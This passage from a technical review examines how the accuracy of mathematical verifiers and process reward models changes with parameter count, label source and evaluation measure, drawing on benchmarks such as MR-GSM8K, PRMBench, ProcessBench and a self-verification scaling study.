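The two models differed less in training computation. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives 7 × 200 = 1,400 for the small model and 34 × 50 = 1,700 for the large one, a difference of about a fifth. The large model scored 6.5 points higher with almost five times the parameters and a quarter of the mathematical training tokens. If more mathematical text makes a better verifier, the gain from size could exceed 6.5 points when both models train on the same amount of text, although repeated passes over the same text probably help less than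 new text.

The Llemma results support the claim that a larger model can make a better verifier, but two sizes are too few to predict the AUC of a third.

### Sampling error

With only 159 test solutions, chance could account for much of these differences. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUC of A, measured on m sound and n flawed solutions:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

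Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random sound solutions both score above one random flawed solution, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one random sound solution scores above two random flawed ones. With A = 0.85, m = 76 and n = 83, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781, which gives a standard error of 0.031, or about 3 points.

If the two Llemma verifiers had been tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4 points, and a 6.5-point gain would be only 1.6 standard errors. But they judged the same solutions. If the sample happens to contain many subtle errors, both AUCs fall, and the shared part of the fall cancels in the difference. For standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r between the two measurements,

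SE of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points and make the gain 2.2 standard errors. That would be moderate evidence for an effect, but the effect's size would still be very uncertain.

The 8-point spread among the smaller verifiers needs more caution, because it compares the highest of six scores with the lowest. Six equally good verifiers, each with an independent error of 3.1 points, would show a spread of about 8 points on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average spread would still be 5 to 6 points. The order of the scores is better evidence that the base model matters, because five equally good verifiers would rank in the same order as their MATH accuracy by chance only once in 120 times.

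### Grade-school problems reverse the order

A larger test set gives a different result. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had annotators check solutions to grade-school problems by MetaMath-7B, a solver fine-tuned on mathematics. For the original problems, 693 solutions were correct and 725 were flawed. In a second set of "reversed" problems, the solver is given the answer and must find a number missing from the question.

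Xia and colleagues ran three of their verifiers on both sets. On the original problems, the verifier built on WizardMath-7B-V1.1 had an AUC of 90.7%, against 88.1% for the one built on Llemma-34B. On the reversed problems, the figures were 86.3% and 84.1%. The standard error of each AUC on the original problems is below 1 point, so the smaller verifier's 2.6-point lead there is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference, even without adjusting for the fact that both verifiers scored the same problems. By that measure, the smaller verifier's lead has at least as much support as the larger verifier's lead on MATH.

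Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. The verifier built on plain Mistral-7B had an AUC of 79.8% on the original problems, almost 11 points below the one built on WizardMath-7B-V1.1, a fine-tuned version of the same model. On MATH the gap was 2.4 points. Many flawed solutions in MR-GSM8K also have a wrong final answer, so skill at solving grade-school problems can help a verifier even when it doesn't follow the steps closely.

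Which verifier does better also depends on the measure. At the standard validity threshold of 0.5, Llemma-34B had the higher F1 on the original problems, 81.0% against 74.1% for the smaller verifier. This F1 averages the scores for sound and flawed solutions and doesn't require the verifier to find the first wrong step. The smaller verifier ranked the solutions better, but the 0.5 threshold suited it less well. Someone with labelled examples could choose a new threshold and might then prefer the smaller verifier.

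The same WizardMath model was useless as a verifier when it was only prompted. Given instructions but no examples by Zeng and colleagues, it accepted 99.3% of the correct solutions but rejected only 0.5% of the flawed ones. They suspect that fine-tuning had tied the model too closely to the format of GSM8K answers. It became a competitive verifier after they trained it on step labels with the new output layer. A model's poor result when prompted may therefore be a weak guide to how well it could verify after training.

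### Redundancy and inserted errors

The larger Llemma model was no better at detecting redundant steps. Xia and colleagues tested this on 300 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with redundant steps, and the AUC was 63.0% at 7 billion parameters and 62.7% at 34 billion. All seven verifiers scored between 62.7% and 65.6%, a range that sampling error could easily produce. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to be correct and put less emphasis on making them concise. The labels may be another cause, since "neutral" in PRM800K also covers ambiguous steps that aren't redundant.

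In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the two verifiers that Xia and colleagues released, one built on WizardMath-7B-V1.1 and the other on Llemma-34B. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert flaws, including redundant steps and circular reasoning. The two verifiers nearly tied on the benchmark's overall score, a weighted mix of the F1 scores for sound and flawed steps. On redundancy alone, the smaller verifier scored 61.0 and the larger 54.8.

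The two verifiers scored nearly the same but made very different errors. The smaller one passed almost four fifths of the flawed steps, while the larger one passed about half but also rejected many more sound steps.

| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% | 60.1 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 63.8% | 60.5 |
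| ReasonEval-7B, retrained | 86.4% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 62.3 |

The last row comes from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the leniency of step scorers partly to imbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout, because a flawed solution usually contains many correct steps. A verifier that learns from each step separately can therefore do well by marking most steps correct.

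Agrawal and colleagues instead trained the verifier on pairs of possible next steps after the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and rewarded it for scoring the right one higher. They made more wrong candidates by taking later steps from a solution and placing them too early, before the steps they depended on. This training closed about three quarters of the gap in balanced accuracy between the 7- and 34-billion-parameter verifiers, without new human labels or parameters.

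They also show why leniency is costly when a developer draws many solutions and keeps one that the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of the solver's solutions that are correct, and α the false acceptance rate. Even if the verifier never rejects a correct solution, the share of correct ones among those it accepts is

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.5, this is 67%, and extra attempts will not raise it. A verifier that makes only false rejections has no such ceiling, because enough attempts will produce a correct solution that it accepts.

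PRMBench results also weaken the case that a base model better at mathematics makes a better verifier. *R-PRM* (2025) lists overall scores of 60.0 for ReasonEval-7B, which is built on WizardMath-7B-V1.1, and 58.3 for a verifier made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is newer and much better at mathematics than WizardMath-7B-V1.1. Most of ReasonEval-7B's lead comes from its separate redundancy score, and the two verifiers were within two points of each other on the other two groups of flaws. The training methods differed, so the stronger base may still have helped, but other differences were enough to hide any benefit.

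### Human labels and automatic labels

The source of the step labels mattered about as much as the base model. A verifier built on Mistral-7B had an AUC of 85.1% on the MATH solutions after training on PRM800K, but 77.3% after training on Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd has almost six times as many solutions but no human step labels.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled a step in a solution by having a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. If at least one attempt reached the right answer, they marked the step as good. They labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way.

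The method labels some wrong steps as good and some correct steps as bad. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer after a wrong step, perhaps because it notices the mistake. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so more than half of such steps get a good label. On a hard problem, the model might also have only a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a correct step, and 43% of those steps would get a bad label.

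The MATH test set is a particularly hard test of these labels because every flawed solution in it reaches the right answer. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a step can count as good if it has the potential to lead to the right answer, as the wrong steps in these solutions do. The human annotators who labelled PRM800K instead judged whether the step itself was correct.

On MR-GSM8K, where many flawed solutions have wrong answers, the order changed. The Math-Shepherd verifier had an AUC of 93.9% on whole solutions to the original problems, higher than any ReasonEval verifier, while the Mistral-7B verifier trained on PRM800K had 79.8%. But Math-Shepherd, unlike PRM800K, includes labelled solutions to GSM8K problems. On single steps of the reversed problems, the verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels did better, with 84.3% against 77.9%. Xia and colleagues attribute the weaker step-level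 results to noise in the automatic labels, but the two datasets also differ in their problems, solvers and number of classes.

### An old verifier on newer solvers

Researchers still use ReasonEval-7B to evaluate solvers far stronger than its starting model. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to reason more briefly. They then used ReasonEval-7B to compare its reasoning with that of the same model trained with a rival method. Their version had higher validity on most of six mathematical benchmarks and lower redundancy on all six.

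The solver answers about 92% of problems correctly on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but the verifier, ReasonEval-7B, was trained from WizardMath-7B-V1.1, which is right on only 31% of attempts at MATH. A verifier can sometimes spot an error in a solution it couldn't have written, but ReasonEval-7B already passes most flawed steps in PRMBench, so a high validity score from it is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

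Differences in solution length could also distort the comparison. Xia and colleagues trained the verifier on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, but the solutions to AIME problems in this comparison average between about 4,400 and 5,400 tokens. Scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step also penalizes long solutions. If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, independently of each other, it will flag at least one step in 39% of sound solutions with 50 steps and in 63% of those with 100. Li and colleagues' solver produced shorter solutions than the other solver on all six benchmarks, which could raise its validity score even if its steps were no better. Length can't easily explain the whole result, though, because one of the clearest gains was on AIME 2025, where the average lengths differed by only 2%.

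## Step-scoring models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Later experiments compare verifiers at up to seven sizes within one family, enough to show how performance changes with size. Researchers were varying verifier size before step scoring existed, and the first results suggested that size mattered little.

### Solver and verifier size in 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, mainly those with 6 and 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a solver on GSM8K, drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier to predict that label after each token. For each new problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. Given enough training problems, this raised accuracy about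 as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

A large solver with a small verifier did significantly better than a small solver with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a solver's good solutions from its bad ones, instead of checking them thoroughly. If so, making the verifier larger would help little.

However, the comparison is weak evidence about verifiers because accuracy after selection depends heavily on the solver. Suppose a large solver is right 40% of the time, and its small verifier accepts every correct solution and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 69% are right. Now suppose a small solver is right 10% of the time, and its large verifier accepts every correct solution and only 10% of the wrong ones. Of these accepted solutions, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%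 are right. The pair with the small verifier is more accurate even though that verifier accepts wrong solutions at three times the rate.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform fine-tuning alone, although the solver was larger too. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. A larger pool evidently contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

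A forecast in their paper shows that a trend in parameters may not hold when training methods change. They made a naive estimate that a fine-tuned solver would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, assuming that accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of size. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured 91.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is more than a million times smaller. The trend applied to models pretrained like GPT-3, and developers had since changed both pretraining and post-training.

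### Seven sizes of one family

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained step scorers on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They published the final version at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

Their verifiers output a probability p that a step is correct. If the label y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the training loss for that step is

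loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and training minimizes the average over all steps. Giving a correct step p = 0.9 costs 0.11, while giving an incorrect step the same score costs 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh most. The main text describes yes-or-no labels like these, but an appendix to the 2025 version describes labels that are themselves probabilities, which leaves some doubt about what the verifiers learned from.

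The training examples came from PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and a mixture of the two called ASLAF. To build the mixture, Chen and colleagues had several language models look for the error in each solution and kept only the steps on which all the models agreed. They took 400,000 examples from each source so that dataset size would not affect the comparison.

The two mathematical test sets were PRM800K and MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from MATH. The main measure was best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems on which the verifier's top choice among N solutions has the right final answer. Verifiers of every size judged solutions from the same solver.

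Accuracy rose quickly across the smaller models and more slowly across the larger ones. Chen and colleagues call this diminishing returns. They plot the seven accuracies but do not give the values in the text.

Diminishing returns are compatible with a scaling law, because a power law produces them. Suppose the error rate were 30% at 0.5 billion parameters and fell in proportion to the parameter count raised to the power −0.1. It would be 23.0% at 7 billion and 18.3% at 72 billion. Adding the first 6.5 billion parameters would remove 7 percentage points and adding the next 65 billion would remove fewer than 5, even though every doubling cut the error rate by the same 7%. The measure could also flatten the curve. Best-of-N accuracy can't exceed the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, so the gains must shrink as a verifier nears that ceiling.

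A fitted formula could help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't fit one, although they could have fitted five or six of the sizes and predicted the rest. They also give no error bars. At 80% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a slowdown of a point or two between neighbouring sizes could be noise. Because they trained only Qwen2.5 models, the flattening may not apply to other families.

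Accuracy also changed unevenly during training, staying flat at first, then jumping, then rising slowly. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "emergence", though the jump was modest. Between about 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the plotted accuracy rose from roughly 82% to 86% on PRM800K and from 74% to 82% on MATH-500.

Even a modest jump could distort a comparison of sizes. Larger verifiers may reach it after less training, much as the 175-billion-parameter verifiers of 2021 needed fewer problems. If researchers trained every size for the same number of steps, they might stop the small verifiers before the jump and overestimate the effect of size.

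Verifiers trained on the filtered mixture beat those trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd at every N. Chen and colleagues credit the diversity of the data, but they had also removed the disputed steps, which made the labels cleaner. Filtering can help without added diversity. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar filter to a single dataset of 860,000 solutions and kept only about 40% of them. A verifier trained on those was much better at finding errors than one trained on the full set with its original labels.

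### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench directly tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, if there is one, in each of 3,400 solutions. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because the steps after it are hard to grade. If a solution gets x = 2 instead of x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the correct answer.

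F1 is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it is low if either is low. On the OlympiadBench problems, a prompted Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters passed 91.7% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 7.7% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 14.2%, although the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 49.7%.

The table shows F1 averaged over the four problem sets. The first six families are ordinary language models. Zheng and colleagues prompted them to check solutions and took a majority vote over eight replies. The last two families were trained to score steps.

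| Family | 1.5 billion | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | – | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | – | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | – |
| Qwen2 | – | 13.6 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | – | 19.9 | – | – | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 | – | 11.1 | – | – | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | – | 5.1 | – | – | 52.7 |
| Skywork-PRM | 36.4 | 42.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | – | 73.5 | – | – | 78.3 |

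The largest model does best in every family, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance improves with size within a family. Only in Qwen2.5 does a smaller model beat a larger one, with the 14-billion-parameter model ahead of the 32-billion-parameter one. Averaging the two parts of the score over the problem sets shows why.

| Qwen2.5 | Flawed solutions with the error located | Sound solutions passed |
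|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| 14 billion | 38.2% | 84.3% |
| 32 billion | 33.9% | 95.5% |
| 72 billion | 46.1% | 93.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model locates fewer errors than the 14-billion-parameter model but accepts more sound solutions. An ordinary average of the two percentages would put the larger model ahead, 64.7% to 61.3%, so the smaller model's lead depends on how the percentages are combined. Most of the improvement from 7 to 72 billion parameters comes from rejecting fewer sound solutions. The largest model rejects about 7% of them, compared with 65% for the smallest, but fails to locate the error in more than half of the flawed solutions.

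Small models can get low scores for opposite reasons. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed only 0.8% to 6.2% of the sound solutions, depending on the problem set, while Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion passed at least 98% and located almost no errors. Some of these failures may have little to do with mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues used a single reply instead of a vote among eight, the same Qwen2.5-Coder model located none of the errors in the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions and passed only 20% of the sound ones. The flawed solutions average about five steps, so even random guesses would have located some errors. Many of the replies were probably unusable, so part of the apparent benefit of size may come from larger models following the instructions better.

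Models of the same size can also score very differently. Llama's score at 70 billion parameters rose from 29.1 to 52.7 between versions 3 and 3.1, which is comparable to the gains the other prompted families made from a roughly tenfold increase in size.

### More parameters or better labels

The two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM verifiers give a cleaner test of size because Zhang and colleagues trained them by the same method, starting from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. They labeled the steps using Math-Shepherd's method of repeated completions and, separately, by prompting a 72-billion-parameter model to check them. They kept a solution only if both methods found the first error at the same step.

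| Problem set | Errors located, 7 billion | Errors located, 72 billion | Sound solutions passed, 7 billion | Sound solutions passed, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 78.7% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| MATH | 68.0% | 74.2% | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7% | 67.9% | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 55.2% | 64.8% | 83.0% | 78.8% |

The larger verifier located more errors on every set, with the biggest gains on the two Olympiad sets. It accepted slightly fewer error-free solutions on three of the four sets, but each of those drops is small enough to be sampling error. Larger size therefore helped these verifiers find errors, whereas it mostly helped the prompted Qwen2.5 models avoid false rejections.

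The benefit is clearer on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report average detection rates of 53.9% for the smaller verifier and 58.1% for the larger, but these averages give the seven such solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Across all 521 solutions, the smaller verifier located the error in 290 (56%) and the larger in 342 (66%), a difference of about three standard errors. The Skywork verifiers show no such gain. The one with 1.5 billion parameters located 93 of these errors and the one with 7 billion located 86.

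Better labels raised F1 far more than a tenfold increase in parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct on several sets of step labels, and F1 ranged from 28.9 with Math-Shepherd to 73.5 with the filtered labels. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added only 4.8 points. These datasets also differ in their problems and solutions. In a comparison that changed only the labels on the same 860,000 solutions, F1 was 46.5 with labels from a prompted 72-billion-parameter model and 40.1 with labels from repeated completions.

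The smaller verifier scored 73.5, while the prompted 72-billion-parameter model that had helped label its training data scored 61.2. A small verifier can thus learn from a large model's labels, which may partly explain why the two verifiers score so close together.

### Picking answers and finding errors

Chen and colleagues, like many others, compared verifiers by best-of-N accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used both this measure and ProcessBench. They had a 7-billion-parameter solver generate eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. A majority vote over the eight answers was right on 66.2% of problems, and at least one answer was right on 74.7%, so a verifier could improve on voting by at most 8.5 points.

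| Verifier | Parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd | 7 billion | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Trained on completion labels | 7 billion | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Trained on labels from a prompted model | 7 billion | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 7 billion | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 69.3% | 78.3 |
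| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, an outcome reward model | 72 billion | 68.9% | 38.9 |

Verifiers can rank in opposite orders on picking answers and detecting errors. Among those trained on completion labels, prompted-model labels and PRM800K's human labels, the verifiers trained on completion labels were best at picking answers and worst at detecting errors. Those trained on human labels were worst at picking answers and best at detecting errors. The two 72-billion-parameter verifiers are less than half a point apart at picking answers but 39 points apart at detecting errors on ProcessBench.

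Best-of-N accuracy rewards a verifier for accepting unsound solutions that end in the right answer. Suppose a verifier chooses among eight solutions, and the only one with the right answer contains a wrong step. A strict verifier rejects that solution and gets no credit, while a lenient one picks it and succeeds. On hard problems, solutions with right answers often contain a wrong step. In ProcessBench, this was true of more than half of the solutions with right answers to Omni-MATH problems.

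A verifier can also do well by judging mainly the final answer. A step scorer's lowest score largely determines its verdict on the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that four published verifiers, including Math-Shepherd's own and the larger Skywork model, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these step scorers were working partly as outcome reward models.

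The measured benefit of size also depends on the solver and the number of candidate solutions. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM led the smaller by 1.7 points when selecting from eight solutions by the 7-billion-parameter solver, but by 0.8 points when the eight came from a 72-billion-parameter solver. With 64 solutions from the smaller solver, on a partly different set of benchmarks, the lead was 3.1 points. A curve based on best-of-N accuracy, like the one for the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, could therefore become steeper or flatter if the solver or the number of candidates changed, even with the same verifiers.

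### Size and data in formal geometry

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compared the benefits of model size and training data in a narrower domain. Their solver received a geometry problem with the diagram's facts written out and produced a derivation ending in a number. They trained outcome verifiers on 31,701 labelled solutions to judge whether that number was right, answering "Yes" or "No".

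For each of 184 hard problems, the solver wrote 16 solutions. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, with more weight if the verifier gave "Yes" a higher probability.

| Verifier | Problems answered correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple majority vote) | 42.9% | – |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, untrained | 47.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained | 53.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained | 57.6% | 93.0% |

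Increasing the verifier's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 4.2 points, while Yue and Qu estimate that training on geometry solutions added 10 to 11 points at either size. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter verifier 10.3 points above its untrained version. But the 7-billion-parameter verifier's 10.5-point gain is over a simple majority vote, so it includes the benefit of using a verifier at all as well as the benefit of training.

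The gain from size is uncertain because it amounts to about eight problems out of 184, and Yue and Qu completed only two training runs of the larger verifier. The larger verifier did better in all six comparisons between one of its runs and a run of the smaller verifier, but no single difference was statistically significant. Size may not be the only cause of the gain, because the larger verifier comes from Qwen3, a newer family than the smaller one's Qwen2.5.

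A larger solver did not clearly improve accuracy. On a separate set of 441 problems, Yue and Qu replaced the 7-billion-parameter solver with a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of problems with at least one right answer among the 16 attempts rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy after the weighted vote rose by 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 2.5. Cobbe and colleagues found a larger benefit from solver size in 2021, though Yue and Qu tested a modest increase, only doubling the solver's size.

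Yue and Qu also had GPT-5.4 check one derivation that reached the right answer for each of 195 problems from the larger set. It accepted 12 as sound, rejected 181 and classed two as uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict in all 20 cases they examined. About 12% of the rejections involved facts that the written description left unclear, so the true number of unsound derivations may be somewhat lower.

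If the training solutions were similar, most of those labelled "Yes" also used unsound reasoning. More data or parameters could then make the verifiers better at recognizing right answers without making them better at checking derivations.

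## Attempts to write the scaling of judgment as a formula

Chen and colleagues trained step scorers of seven sizes but did not fit a formula to the results. In the closest attempt at a formula for mathematics, *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models check their own solutions and proposed that one measure of the benefit grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

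The experiments mainly used base models without post-training, to avoid differences unrelated to scale. The largest test covered 21 models from six families in the Qwen, Llama and Yi series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### The gap and the relative gap

Song and colleagues had a model write 128 solutions to each of about 1,300 GSM8K problems and judge each solution once. They then discarded the solutions it rated poorly. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which this filtering raises accuracy. Lu and colleagues call the same quantity the verifier gain. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so the gap doesn't measure whether a model detects wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

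The model judges solutions in four formats. In the multiple-choice format, it answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" without reasoning, and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score. In two others, it writes a short justification, then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the fourth, a knockout tournament, it compares solutions in pairs until one is left.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however well it judges. The relative gap allows for this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement:

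relative gap = gap / (100% − accuracy of all solutions)

An improvement from 50% to 53% is an absolute gap of 3 points and a relative gap of 6%, because it covers 3 of the 50 points left to gain. An improvement from 90% to 92% is an absolute gap of 2 points but a relative gap of 20%, or 2 of the 10 points left. The relative gap can therefore grow with scale while the absolute gap stays flat or shrinks.

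Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each problem and then average the results, which gives more weight to gains on problems the solver nearly always gets right. Suppose filtering raises accuracy on one problem from 90% to 95% and lowers it on another from 10% to 5%. The average gap is zero, but the relative gaps are 50% and −5.6%, which average 22%. The two measures can also have opposite signs on real data. When Qwen1.5-7B kept only the solutions it scored 9 or 10, its accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but its relative gap was slightly negative.

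### A straight line in the logarithm of compute

If C is pretraining compute, the conjecture is

relative gap = a + b log C

with different constants a and b for each family. Each doubling of compute would then add the same amount to the relative gap. The conjecture covers only those ways of asking that produce a steady trend, such as the written score. It also can't hold indefinitely, since no relative gap can exceed 100%.

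Qwen1.5 has the most sizes. The table shows its results when a model kept the solutions it scored 8 or higher, and when it kept the top 20% of its solutions by multiple-choice score.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score | Relative gap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | −1.6% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% | 4.0% |
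| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% | 15.8% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | −15.5% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% | −6.7% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% | 18.7% |

The absolute gap from written scores barely changes between 4 and 72 billion parameters, while the relative gap roughly doubles. Across the six families, the relative gap from written scores rises on 14 of the 15 steps from one size to the next, so Song and colleagues are almost right to describe it as growing monotonically. The exception is the step from 4 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen1.5.

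The trend is sensitive to the pass mark. Raising it from 8 to 9 changes Qwen1.5-7B's relative gap from 5.5% to −0.4% and turns a small dip into a large one. Song and colleagues reported the thresholds that worked best and found that they were the same for most models.

They did not test whether a line fitted to smaller models predicts a larger one. Their tables have enough data to do this roughly for the four families with at least three sizes. The forecasts below come from fitting a straight line to all but the largest model in each family. The fits use parameter count instead of compute, which gives the same forecasts if every model in a family was trained on the same amount of text.

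| Family | Sizes in the fit | Largest model | Predicted relative gap | Measured relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 to 32 billion (six models) | 72 billion | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 to 7 billion (three models) | 72 billion | 25.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 70 billion | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 billion | 34 billion | 39.5% | 16.7% |

The forecasts are too low for two families and too high for the other two. The last two rows are weak tests, because two models of similar size are not enough to estimate a slope well. But the Qwen2 forecast uses models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and is still off by almost 11 points. Qwen2's relative gap rose by about 5 points per doubling from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.2 points per doubling from 7 to 72 billion. In Llama 2, the slope instead became almost three times as steep. The curves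 bend in opposite directions, so either the relationship is nonlinear in at least one family or the data are very noisy.

Song and colleagues repeated the Qwen1.5 experiment with more and less random sampling to test whether the linear trend was robust. The relative gap again rose almost linearly, except for the 14-billion-parameter model when sampling was most random. They call their analysis observational and leave a more extensive study of scaling laws to future work.

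### The solver's share of the trend

When a model checks its own work, a larger model is both a better solver and, perhaps, a better verifier. The relative gap rises with either. If F is the false acceptance rate and A the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts, some algebra gives

relative gap = 1 − F/A

A rising relative gap doesn't prove that verifiers improve with scale, because it can rise with the solver's accuracy while the verifier's error rates stay the same. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 84% of correct solutions and 28% of incorrect ones. If the solver is right 50% of the time, the verifier accepts 56% of all solutions, so the relative gap is 1 − 0.28/0.56, or 50%. The relative gap rises to 60% for a solver that is right 75% of the time and to 66% for one that is right 95% of the time, while the absolute gap falls from 25 points to 15 and then to about 3.

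The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how well the Qwen1.5 models told correct solutions from incorrect ones. The estimate is the ratio of a model's acceptance rate for correct solutions to its acceptance rate for incorrect ones, which is 1 if it accepts both equally often. The published accuracies and absolute gaps imply a ratio of about 1.04 at 1.8 billion parameters, 1.08 to 1.09 from 4 to 32 billion, and 1.14 at 72 billion. By this estimate, the models between 4 and 32 billion parameters were equally poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and their relative gap rose mainly because they solved more problems.

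The estimate is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard. It may also understate the larger verifiers' skill, since they were judging errors made by stronger solvers, which tend to be harder to detect. But ratios this close to 1 fit another observation by Song and colleagues, that every model they plotted gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. The models passed most of their own solutions, whether or not they were correct.

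### Small models, multiple choice and sudoku

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve by checking themselves. Their figures support this for judgments with written reasoning, where Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B gained between −0.02 and 0.72 points. The conclusion is too strong for multiple-choice judgments, where Qwen2-0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama-2-7B gained 2.2 when they kept the top fifth of their answers.

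Multiple-choice judgments are unstable, though. In Qwen1.5, keeping the top fifth of solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points at 7 billion parameters, lowered it by 5.6 points at 14 billion and raised it by 4.8 points at 72 billion. Small changes in the threshold also matter. Qwen2-0.5B gained 3.8 points when it kept solutions it rated at least 70% likely to be correct, but lost 6.6 points when the threshold was 80%. Song and colleagues attribute some of the instability to multiple choice pushing accuracy on many problems towards 0% or 100%, whereas written reasoning raises accuracy slightly on most problems.

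The sudoku results depart furthest from a straight line. Each of the 288 puzzles is a 4-by-4 grid with one solution, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Solving sudoku grids of arbitrary size is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but checking a proposed solution is quick. If easy checking were enough, even small models should benefit.

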